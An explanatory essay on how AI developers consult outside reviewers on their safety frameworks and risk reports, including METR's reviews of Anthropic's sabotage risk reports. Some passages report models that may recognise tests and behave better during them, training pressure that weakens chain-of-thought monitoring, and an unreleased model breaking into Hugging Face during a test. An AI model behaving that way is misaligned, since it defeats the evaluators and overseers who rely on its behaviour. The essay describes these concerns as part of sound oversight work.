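# How outside consultation shapes AI developers' safety strategies and roadmaps

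## What is an AI developer's safety plan, and who outside the company is asked about it?

An AI developer's safety plan is the set of documents in which the company states what severe dangers it expects from its advanced AI models and what it will do about them. Examples of these dangers are a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon and one that attacks computer networks on its own. Three of the leading developers publish such plans, namely Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini).

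The companies' own staff write these plans, and their executives and directors approve them. Outside consultation means asking people who neither work for the developer nor make its decisions to comment on the plan, before or after the company adopts it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives one reason for consulting outsiders. The company wants to answer to the public for its decisions, but publishing some of the evidence would help attackers or competitors, so it shows that evidence to selected outsiders and has them share their conclusions.

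### The documents

The central document is the safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer watches for and what it will do when a model has them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) is a current example. According to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026), the framework defines five "critical capability levels", each the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. Two lower "tracked" levels cover harm that would be significant but not severe, and an alert threshold just below each critical level warns that a model may soon reach it.

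Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI's is its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes one case of a framework in use. OpenAI judged that Astra, an unreleased model, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That put Astra at the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards.

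A safety roadmap is a dated list of goals. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as it stood on 19 October 2026, Anthropic committed to automating its investigations of attacks by January 2027 and completing most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. The public version leaves out some details, but staff, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees separate from management, receive the full text.

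Research agendas are looser and name problems that a developer means to work on, often without knowing whether a solution exists. Anthropic includes part of its agenda in the roadmap as "moonshot R&D". One such project produced a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Another built mock research environments with extreme security to find out how much productivity researchers would lose.

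A risk report is a developer's written assessment of how dangerous its current models are and whether its safeguards are sufficient. In the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the chapter on misalignment (models pursuing aims their makers did not intend) consists of eight numbered claims with arguments for each. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The chapter also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

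A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It looks much like a risk report, but it applies to one decision, while a risk report covers a company's whole range of models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists safety cases among the company's new processes. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own employees, and another before it reaches customers.

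### What binds the developer

Very little of this is legally binding. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, as voluntary, and covers its legal duties, such as those under California's SB 53, in separate compliance documents. OpenAI likewise has a Frontier Governance Framework. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, an essay on a personal website, describes that framework as a more legal version of the company's preparedness work.

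The voluntary part varies in how firmly it binds Anthropic. The RSP contains some plain commitments, such as publishing a risk report every three to six months and not using non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns. The roadmap's goals are weaker, because Anthropic calls them public goals that it will grade itself against and keeps the right to change them, though it promises to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal merely because it failed to reach it. The recommendations for the whole industry are weaker still, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. These differences matter a good deal to an outside adviser, because a suggestion that would require almost nothing of the company as a recommendation could delay a model if adopted as a commitment.

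Developers can and do amend their safety commitments. In earlier versions of its RSP, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in the February 2026 rewrite, arguing that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It now promises to delay a highly capable model in narrower circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one. Anthropic has also weakened smaller commitments, such as the one to give every employee with regular clearance the unredacted risk reports. Since July 2026, version 3.4 has required it to share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest receive a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since September 2023. Google, by Rijo's count, published four editions of its framework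 in 23 months.

### Who drafts, approves and amends

Anthropic has the clearest rule for amending its safety plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT" (the Long-Term Benefit Trust). The rule does not require the trustees' consent. It also does not provide for comment from people outside the company, and Anthropic need not publish the new text before the day it takes effect.

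Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft each risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and decide what to do about the models. The board and the trustees normally receive only the result, but their explicit approval is required when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to a danger that other developers' models already pose. The RSP also requires Anthropic to maintain a roadmap and share it with the board and the trust, but neither has to approve it.

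OpenAI writes that its determinations about a model "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group, and that the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The framework itself has been under revision since the summer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company had decided most of the text, which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. She traces the decision to two events, neither of which was a comment from a reader of the framework. OpenAI had found that Astra might be at the critical level, and one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

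Google also makes the decisions internally. Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, and an Artificial General Intelligence Futures Council of Google's senior managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet. ConductAtlas, a secondary source whose summary may follow an earlier edition of the Frontier Safety Framework, adds that a corporate governance body must approve the safety case before a model's general release. About amendments, Google DeepMind says only, on its frontier safety page, that it will keep developing the framework as it identifies new risks. Version 3.1 added a description of internal governance, but a newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that section "thin" and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to anyone outside.

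Google may also have moved its risk assessors to the part of the company that deals with regulators. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, reported for the Russian technology site iXBT that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks would leave DeepMind in September for the Google unit that handles public policy and government relations.

### The forms consultation takes

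The least formal kind of consultation is private comment on a draft. Under the RSP, Anthropic will "usually" seek feedback on a draft risk report from "trusted external parties with relevant expertise". Anthropic chooses these people, and the policy sets no criteria for choosing them and does not require the company to name them or publish their comments. Any external feedback goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the trustees then receive the report with the internal feedback, but the policy does not mention giving them the external feedback. Google DeepMind's commitment is even less specific, as it undertakes to involve external parties "where required or appropriate".

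Commissioned review has much stricter rules, at least at Anthropic. The reviewing organisation must know how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead. It must also have reasons to be candid and no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people who do the review must have no family or romantic ties to anyone there. Anthropic selects the reviewer in consultation with its board, and since April 2026 the trustees must approve the choice. Reviewers read the private version of the report, from which Anthropic removes only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They also publish a written assessment.

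Anthropic has to commission such a review only when the report covers a model that can automate AI research to the degree the RSP specifies and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. The trustees can also request a review at any time. In other cases Anthropic is only working "toward a practice" of review, but it has already done more than the minimum. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, carried out several reviews of its risk reports over the past year. About once a year, Anthropic also separately commissions a third party to check whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether those procedures were any good.

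A standing advisory council is a fixed group of outsiders that a developer appoints and briefs repeatedly, so its members build up knowledge that a one-time reviewer lacks. Despite their names, Google's Futures Council and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group do not fit this definition. The first consists of managers and directors, and the second is part of the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closer, because its trustees are separate from management and receive regular briefings on models, tests and safeguards. But they also approve reviewers and, in some cases, risk reports, so their role includes making decisions for the company, which goes beyond outside consultation in the strict sense.

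In open public comment, anyone may respond, but respondents see only what the developer has published. Anthropic (2026) describes a small, informal example on its page of RSP updates. After it released version 3.0 in February, readers pointed out two unclear passages, and it reworded both in April. In one, on the threshold for automated research, "doubling the rate of progress" could have meant the progress of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. The company said that neither edit significantly changed the policy's substance.

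The outsiders who see the most are embedded evaluators, researchers who work inside a developer for a time with access to unreleased models, internal data or staff. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have had office space at Anthropic since October 2026 and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, apart from customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic chose METR, and Reuters cites experts who doubt the evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI both decide who reviews them. The same doubt applies to private comment and commissioned review, though the trustees' approval of reviewers partly addresses it. Anthropic's chief executive has since proposed writing embedded evaluators into legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei,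 2026).

### Testing a model and advising on a plan

Most of what outsiders do for these companies is testing, not advising on safety plans. Testers find out whether a model can do something dangerous or whether a safeguard holds. Advising on a plan means considering whether its thresholds are in the right place, whether its goals are the ones that matter, and what the company should do when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* mentions hundreds of participants in the company's bug bounty, which rewards people for finding ways around the safeguards on its models. Each successful entry gives Anthropic a fault to repair, but the company can run the bounty without asking participants whether those safeguards were the right ones to build.

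OpenAI's programme for outside assessment has a similar balance. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico reports in *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* that the company set out four kinds of work in September 2026. Outsiders may test capabilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, examine critical safeguards, investigate serious cases of misaligned behaviour, and assess safety cases. Only the last is a review of a written argument, and it judges whether one system is safe enough without changing the wider framework.

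Reviews of risk reports fall between the two jobs. METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, comment on Anthropic's reasoning as well as on its models. SecureBio has published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing a chapter of the next. The RSP also calls for external reviewers to recommend ways to reduce the risks further, which lets them criticise the plan, but it does not require Anthropic to reply to their recommendations.

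## How can one tell genuine consultation from cosmetic consultation?

Consultation is cosmetic if nothing the commenters said could have changed the plan. A reader cannot tell this from the finished document alone, because an unchanged plan may have been open to change, and a developer may have intended the changes in a revised plan all along. Outsiders therefore have to rely on indirect signs, of which five are useful: whether the decision was still open, whether the comments reached the people who decide, whether the text changed on an important point, whether the developer gave reasons for rejecting suggestions, and whether the commenters were free to publish. Most of these signs come from town planning and administrative law, where public bodies have long consulted residents.

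### Arnstein's ladder

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), the best-known account of sham consultation, examines federal programmes that promised residents of poor American neighbourhoods a part in planning. It ranks forms of participation on eight rungs by how much power they gave residents over the result. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials set out to educate or "cure" the residents. Arnstein calls the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because residents can hear and speak but officials keep the right to decide. On the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control), residents negotiate over decisions or make them.

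Consultation is thus only the fourth rung, and Arnstein calls it a "window-dressing ritual" when officials offer nothing more. They can then count the people who came to a meeting or filled in a questionnaire and present the number as participation. At one meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, officials asked 300 residents to vote by show of hands on each part of a proposal. The first question was whether they favoured a health clinic, which an observer compared to asking who favours motherhood.

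Most of what AI developers offer would sit on the fourth or fifth rung of Arnstein's ladder. Private comment on a draft is consultation, the fourth rung, and a standing council of hand-picked advisers looks like placation, the fifth. Anthropic's trustees come closer to partnership because they have the power to approve its outside reviewers, but that power covers little else besides some of the risk reports.

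Arnstein admitted that the ladder was a simplification, since real programmes might need 150 rungs and neither residents nor officials are a single bloc. Drawing on health care in five countries, Tritter and McCallum argue in *The snakes and ladders of user involvement* that Arnstein's exclusive attention to power limits what involving users can achieve. The objection has some force for AI, since a biosecurity specialist who comments on a safety framework may simply want a threshold corrected and have no wish to help run the company. Arnstein was also writing about people with little money or political voice, whereas a developer usually consults specialists. Her basic distinction still applies, because a specialist can have a voice in a decision without having any share in making it.

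### Tests from law and from research on participation

English law has rules that address the same concern. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014). After the government cut its funding for council tax relief, Haringey, a London council, proposed to pass the shortfall on to claimants below pension age. It asked residents how to distribute the reduction but did not mention that it could instead raise council tax, cut services or use its reserves. Only about 20 of the 1,287 responses brought up such alternatives.

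The court unanimously held the consultation unlawful. It endorsed four requirements from a 1985 case, known as the Gunning tests:

- The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
- It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposal intelligently.
- It must allow adequate time for a response.
- It must conscientiously take the responses into account before it decides.

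Fairness may also require an authority to describe the options it has discarded, but Purchase notes in a comment on the case that an authority may still generally consult on the option it prefers. These rules bind public authorities, not companies, so for an AI developer they are only a standard of comparison. Even though the rules bound Haringey, the court did not order it to consult again, because it thought that would be disproportionate.

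Rowe and Frewer (2000), in *Public Participation Methods*, compiled a longer list of criteria for involving the public in science and technology policy, including early involvement, genuine influence on policy, transparency, and independence from the sponsor (the body that pays for the exercise). They think a sponsor's willingness to accept independent participants and organisers helps distinguish a real effort from an attempt to legitimise a decision already made. The evidence behind the list is thin, as they acknowledge, and much of it consists of suggestions by academics and practitioners, because controlled experiments on participation are hard to run.

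### Participation in AI companies

Researchers began to apply these ideas to AI a few years before the first safety frameworks appeared. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned of "participation-washing", in which a company uses the language of participation while extracting something from the people involved. They distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation as work includes labelling data or solving the picture puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots, often without pay or acknowledgement. Participation as justice means a long-term partnership that benefits both sides.

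They describe consultation as short projects with no continuing commitment to the people consulted. It can become a performance, as in their example from city planning, where a city requires workshops for a building permit and planners then have a reason to hold them even if they ignore everything the participants say. A rule requiring AI developers to consult could have the same effect if regulators checked only that a consultation had taken place.

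The most direct evidence on AI companies comes from *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that takes no money from technology companies. Between September 2022 and January 2023, they interviewed nine people at commercial AI labs, from start-ups to large companies, and three outside experts. They asked the interviewees what they understood by public participation, which methods they had used or seen, and what hindered it.

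One interview study concluded that participants had no decision-making power and that their input had little lasting effect on the labs. Participation was expensive, no particular team was clearly responsible for it, and staff who promoted it often got no recognition. Interviewees most often mentioned consultation, generally with subject experts and usually about a product's design or usability. One recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants, a clear sign of cosmetic consultation. Another described a general discussion of AI's benefits and harms that lacked focus and, in the company's view, had no useful impact.

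The sample is small and not random. The researchers sent 47 personal invitations, and many participants already had an interest in the subject. That probably makes the findings more discouraging, since interested people should have known of good examples if their companies had any. But the interviews ended months before Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, and they dealt mainly with public involvement in products and research. They show how labs treated outside input at the time, but are weaker evidence of how a developer now treats an expert's comments on a safety framework.

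### Applying the five tests

An outsider can begin by checking the dates to see whether a decision was still open. Since Anthropic can publish a new RSP on the day it takes effect, public comments can normally influence only the next version. The range of choices also matters. Rowe and Frewer describe residents who may choose between sites for a hazardous facility but could not question whether it is needed. A developer would do something similar if it asked researchers to rank ten safety projects without letting them propose others.

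The timing of a consultation can be a misleading sign of whether it is genuine. The New Haven officials used the early stage of their proposal as a reason to postpone participation. They told residents that it was only a request for planning money and that deep involvement would follow once the money arrived. In Philadelphia, the city asked community leaders to endorse a finished application of more than 400 pages, but pressure could still change it. The leaders threatened a protest and won a couple of weeks to review the application. The city then included their substitute section on participation word for word, which gave residents five of the eleven seats on the policy-making committee.

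Whether comments reach the people who decide depends mostly on the company's internal procedures. Groves and colleagues found that nobody was clearly in charge of outside input in the labs they studied, and in that situation a good comment may never reach anyone who can act on it. It helps to have a published route for comments, such as the one in Anthropic's policy for feedback on risk reports, but the people who receive them may still ignore them. The US housing department required cities to give residents "clear and direct access to the decision-making process", and Arnstein reports that many mayors took this as permission to keep residents in an advisory role.

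A change in the text is the easiest sign to check, provided the developer publishes both the draft and the final version. The change should also affect what the company will do, for example by setting a different threshold in a safety framework, adding a condition for releasing a model, or turning a recommendation into a commitment. Consultation in Denver led to a substantive change of this kind. Planners had assumed that poor residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed their cheques, and the two sides agreed to replace the education programme with new credit institutions. Anthropic's two rewordings of April 2026 were useful but not substantive in this sense.

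Comparing texts can make genuine consultation look cosmetic, because a sound plan may survive serious criticism unchanged. It also doesn't show whether practice changed, since a developer can revise the text and carry on as before, or change its practice without revising the text.

Readers can most easily find a developer's reasons for rejecting suggestions in a response record, a published list of the comments it received, what it did about each, and why. Writing one forces the developer to address comments it would rather ignore, and lets readers judge whether its answers are good. But a bad answer can still look impressive. At a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, black residents asked why the city planned four playgrounds for the white district of a neighbourhood and two for theirs. An official gave a long technical explanation about land costs that most of them did not understand, and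 they endorsed the plan. According to Arnstein, observers from the federal anti-poverty office could see that fairer options existed. AI developers have a similar advantage over outsiders, because they can appeal to technical details or confidential evidence that commenters cannot check.

Neither the Gunning tests nor Rowe and Frewer's criteria include the commenters' freedom to publish. This freedom matters more with AI developers than with a city council, because so much of the developers' consultation is private. Commenters who may publish what they said can point out that a response record omitted or softened their main objection. Otherwise, everyone else has to rely on the developer's account. Even with permission, a researcher who hopes for further access or funding may choose to keep quiet. Three of the 12 people Groves and colleagues interviewed refused to be quoted, even anonymously.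 Commenters can also have good reasons for silence, for example when a comment describes how to get around a safeguard.

### Why influence is hard to measure

Even complete information on all five points would not show how much of the final plan is due to the comments. Political scientists have the same difficulty with lobbying, which *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) reviews. The paper gives the usual definition of influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences. To show influence, a researcher must establish that the decision would have been different without the actor's involvement.

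One obstacle is that the developer may have already planned the change. If a company intends to tighten its security rules and three commenters then recommend the same thing, the published record will show that it adopted three comments.

Other obstacles make influence look smaller than it was. A drafter who expects criticism may remove its cause in advance. In Dür's example, the European Commission probably considers how farmers' groups will react before it proposes any farm policy reform, so those groups can be influential without much visible lobbying. A developer might make a vague threshold precise because it knows which critics would otherwise object, and those critics would then have no comment to point to. When advice is private, a researcher may mistake a lack of evidence for a lack of influence. Finally, an adviser may have prevented something worse. If the sales team wanted to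 weaken a commitment and an outside expert persuaded the company to keep it, the text would be the same before and after the consultation.

Dür compares three ways of measuring influence. Process-tracing uses documents and interviews to follow a request step by step from the person who made it to the decision. It tends to underestimate influence because some steps usually leave no evidence. Surveys ask participants or observers who was influential, which is simple but measures only perceptions. In European trade policy, for example, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complain about the other's influence. The third method, which Dür calls preference attainment, compares the result with what each group wanted. It can detect influence that nobody saw being exercised, but it tends to overestimate influence, since a group may get what it wanted for unrelated reasons. Dür suggests combining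 it with process-tracing so that their opposite errors partly cancel out.

A company that announces how many comments it adopted is using a crude form of preference attainment, and the figure can greatly overstate the consultation's influence. In an invented example, a developer receives 40 comments on a draft roadmap and adopts 24 of them, or 60%. Dated internal drafts show that it had already planned 18 of those changes before it asked anyone, so at most 6 changes, or 15% of the comments, can be due to the consultation. Of those 6, 4 improve the wording and 2 alter the company's priorities, so at most 5% of the comments changed what the company will work on.

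Something else, such as a new law or an accident at another company, may have caused some of the 6 changes, so the 15% is an upper limit, provided that the company would have made the 18 planned changes anyway. If it had been about to drop 3 of those until commenters spoke in their favour, the limit would rise to 9, or 22.5%. An outsider without the internal drafts could not do this calculation and would know only the 60%.

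A figure of 5% also doesn't necessarily mean that the consultation failed. Dür points out that a group that wins on only a fifth of the issues may have won on every issue it cared about. Two changes of priority could matter more than all the other suggestions combined, so someone has to judge how important each change is as well as count the changes.

### When consultation changes little

Some consultations change little but are still worth holding because they can find errors, such as the ambiguous threshold in Anthropic's policy. Finding such an ambiguity early is much better than finding it when a model is close to the threshold and staff disagree about what the rule requires.

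Consultation can also confirm that a plan is sound. If capable critics with good access look hard for a serious flaw and find none, the developer and the public have more reason to trust the plan. How much more depends on how likely they were to find a flaw if there was one, so a reviewer who had only two days and a redacted summary provides very little reassurance.

The commenters may benefit too. They learn how the developer reasons and which problems it has not solved, and they can use that in their own research or advice to governments. The Alan Turing Institute's *Climbing the Ladder*, discussing Arnstein's model, similarly says that people who do not want power over a decision, or could not exercise it, may benefit from other forms of empowerment. Rowe (2008) lists greater trust and mutual learning among the expected benefits of public engagement, but says there is little empirical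 evidence for any of them.

This defence is stronger for technical questions than for questions of value. Rowe and Frewer think that decisions based mainly on knowledge probably need less public involvement than those based on values. A developer may well know more than its commenters about how to measure a model's skill at finding software flaws, but it has no such advantage in judging how much risk to the public is acceptable. If it rejects every comment about acceptable risk, its expertise does not explain why.

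The defence also applies only if the comments could have changed the plan. Rowe and Frewer suggest that sponsors agree beforehand how they will use the results of an exercise. An AI developer could do this by writing down, before sending out the draft, which parts it is willing to change and what kind of evidence would persuade it. If the plan then stayed the same, outsiders could check whether the commenters had produced such evidence.

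## What changed when developers showed their drafts to outside researchers?

Developers seldom publish the advice they receive together with the draft it concerned. In three cases, though, enough is public to compare the advice with the result. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent out a draft statement of the company's strategy before publishing it in February 2023. In 2025, OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its method for estimating the worst harm people could do with an open-weight model it was about to release. And since August 2025, Anthropic has let METR, the nonprofit evaluator, review several of its risk reports. The developer changed something every time, usually its wording, explanations or experiments, but left most of the outsiders' biggest objections unresolved.

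### OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"

Altman's post, "Planning for AGI and beyond", set out how OpenAI meant to approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans. The company would keep releasing stronger models so that society could adapt gradually and OpenAI could learn from experience. At the end he thanked ten named people for reviewing drafts. Two of them sat on OpenAI's board and two were executives at Microsoft, its largest investor, so not all were strictly outsiders.

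One of the ten was Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that considers advanced AI likely to kill everyone. Soares later published his comments alongside the draft and the final text, and marked what Altman had cut and added. He withheld some passages of the draft at Altman's request, so a few comparisons are incomplete.

The closest match between a comment and a change concerns the balance between safety and capability progress. Altman's draft said that OpenAI often had to make progress on both together. Soares replied that capabilities tended to run far ahead, and that people would die if the ratio stayed about where it was. In the final version, Altman added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase, though he attached no number or date to this goal.

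Other changes were smaller. In the draft, Altman presented the gradual release of models as a way to "avoid" humanity having only one chance to get things right. Soares doubted it would help with the dangers he expected, and suspected it was a rationalisation for doing enjoyable work. Altman replaced "avoid" with "minimize" and kept the policy. He had also hoped that AGI would amplify "human will". Soares objected that a good future takes more than giving everybody more power, and offered to endorse amplifying the best parts of humanity. Altman settled on amplifying "humanity", which Soares thought sounded nice but meant little.

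Altman also deleted a sentence that referred back to OpenAI's approach to alignment research. Soares had commented that the approach basically wouldn't work unless the early systems were already very well aligned. The deletion doesn't show that OpenAI had given up the approach.

Altman made no changes in response to Soares's objections to the strategy itself. Soares did not believe that regular releases would smooth out the sudden changes he expected, and he compared early, equal access to AGI to putting a nuclear bomb in every household. He had hoped to start a discussion, but none followed.

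Soares thought Altman had cut and rephrased sentences so that people with other expectations, sometimes including Soares, could accept them, but had not engaged with the arguments enough to change his own mind on the important points. Soares is a party to the dispute, and he set a high standard, because he wanted Altman to rethink how AI would develop. He also partly blamed himself, because he had praised many passages and phrased his criticism gently, which may have made major disagreements look minor. He therefore added blunter versions of the criticism when he published it.

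This consultation does well on some of the tests from the previous section. Soares commented before publication, his comments went straight to the person who decided, and he could publish nearly all of them. But Altman gave him no reasons for his decisions, and only the text of a post was open to change, since OpenAI was already carrying out the strategy it described. Also, no one can tell which of the ten reviewers prompted a given edit. Altman may have added the sentence about the ratio because someone else asked for it, or because he thought of it himself.

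Most readers in February 2023 saw only the finished post and the list of names. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared the post to an imaginary statement in which ExxonMobil says it has listened at length to the world's top environmentalists and will do everything they want once climate change starts to be a real threat. An environmentalist might feel heard, but ExxonMobil would still decide when the threat had become real.

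### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train further. Because a developer cannot take such a model back, OpenAI first tried to find out what an attacker could turn it into. It trained the model to comply with harmful requests and to do well at biology and hacking, then measured whether the result reached "High", the level below "Critical" in its Preparedness Framework. METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang examined this method as outside reviewers.

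According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers received an early draft of the paper on the method, unpublished details of the training data, and results from a trial run on an older model, and they could question the paper's authors for an hour. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent and 2 of the 10 less urgent ones.

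Several of these changes affected the experiments as well as the write-up. One of the four biology tests, ProtocolQA, measures whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. As METR (2025) explains, an earlier OpenAI model had beaten the expert baseline on the other three tests but not on ProtocolQA, so that one test could decide whether a model counted as High. METR asked for checks on the test and for training data that resembled it more closely. An earlier version of ProtocolQA turned out to have overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. It also added the kind of training data METR had requested and built a similar test from material not available online.

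OpenAI published reasons for declining three of the urgent recommendations:

- A reviewer wanted every test to let the model make several attempts and count the best. OpenAI had partly done this elsewhere and expected little from repeating it everywhere.
- A reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because the test covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same warning, and added that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.
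- A reviewer proposed a way of comparing how often open and closed models refuse requests. OpenAI thought the comparison would reveal little, since its closed models had rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks it used for testing.

That record of responses is partial, but better than the one Soares got. OpenAI gave no reasons in the model card for declining the other eight recommendations, although METR confirms that it received OpenAI's explanations privately.

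METR made 17 of the recommendations and kept its own tally of what happened to them.

| Kind of recommendation | Implemented, of all made | Implemented, of the highly urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's full abilities | 5 of 7 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional tests | 2 of 6 | 1 of 1 |
| Safeguards | 0 of 1 | none made |
| Other information | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 8 of 17 | 5 of 6 |

METR reports that OpenAI claims to have adopted 9 of the 17, while METR counts 8. The difference probably comes from METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI lists the criteria among the things it clarified, but METR considers the request only partially addressed. OpenAI first replied that it makes these decisions through a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risk, but it didn't disclose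 the thresholds or the reasoning behind them.

The totals don't fit together easily either. Subtracting METR's 17 recommendations, 6 of them urgent, leaves the other two reviewers with 5 recommendations but 6 urgent ones. This is possible only if the reviewers overlapped and rated the same suggestion differently, or if OpenAI and METR counted in different ways. A difference of one or two in such figures is therefore not very meaningful.

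OpenAI had also limited in advance what the reviewers could usefully recommend. A suggestion was in scope if it concerned better testing, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data that OpenAI could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also included safeguards. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. The adoption rate of 9 in 12 therefore measures how OpenAI responded to advice that it had already limited to testing improvements it could make in about three weeks.

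OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group received the recommendations before it concluded that even the retrained model fell short of High. METR was less free to publish than Soares because a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR kept its conclusions, but OpenAI asked it to remove a passage about how the published paper differed from the earlier draft, because the company treats drafts as confidential.

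### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's work with Anthropic provides the longest record, beginning with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether Claude models already in use might act against Anthropic's intentions in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and judged the risk very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for duties it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, and published it with an internal review and one by METR.

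METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a review process that took just over two months. Anthropic shared the unredacted draft and its proposed redactions on 20 August, and the internal review soon afterwards. METR asked the company to confirm a long list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. To check for misrepresentation, METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic agreed, but METR had completed only one interview when it published. That employee's beliefs were broadly consistent with the company's statements.

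Anthropic corrected a factual claim after METR asked for details about it. Anthropic monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the written reasoning becomes less reliable as evidence. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on its models. When it looked again, it found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and it revised parts of the report. METR also recommended avoiding such pressure where possible, and welcomed the steps Anthropic had suggested toward this for future models.

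Over the whole exchange, METR's list of significant issues shrank from 6 to 3 and its list of minor ones from 17 to 9. These figures are only a rough guide, because some of the remaining issues were new and Anthropic had settled others in conversation. METR agreed the risk was low but still thought Anthropic was too confident in its alignment tests, since a model might recognise a test and behave better during it.

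METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) allows a cleaner comparison of before and after. It covers the draft report on Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic shared on 11 February 2026. METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March, which METR also reviewed. METR (2026) published both reviews and recommended the first to readers because it covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it.

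The first review lists 8 significant and 15 minor issues. The revision removed 2 of the significant issues and 6 of the minor ones. Anthropic could deal with these eight issues mainly by rewriting. For example, METR had complained that the report did not make clear what abilities a model would need to commit sabotage, and that it considered only one stage of training as a source of bad goals. The biggest remaining issues required new evidence. METR wanted Anthropic to study how often Opus 4.6 recognised that it was in a test and how this affected its behaviour. It also wanted firmer evidence about the limits of the model's abilities than a survey of 16 employees.

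The revised report came six days after the draft review, which is hardly enough time for new experiments. That explains only part of the delay, because METR had already raised the problem of models recognising tests in its October 2025 review.

Anthropic could have resolved another remaining objection by adding one sentence. In 2025, it listed the assumptions that must hold before its conclusion could apply to later models, including that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale. The new report omitted this assumption, and METR asked Anthropic to restore it. The March edition of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) still lists the omission as a disagreement. Restoring the assumption would have given Anthropic one more condition to check before reusing the assessment.

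Anthropic also persuaded METR to drop three issues and downgrade a fourth by privately sending it information that was not in the draft. For example, METR had wanted to know why the new model refused requests for help with safety research less often than earlier models did, and Anthropic's explanation satisfied it. The public report does not include that explanation or any resulting change to the text, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

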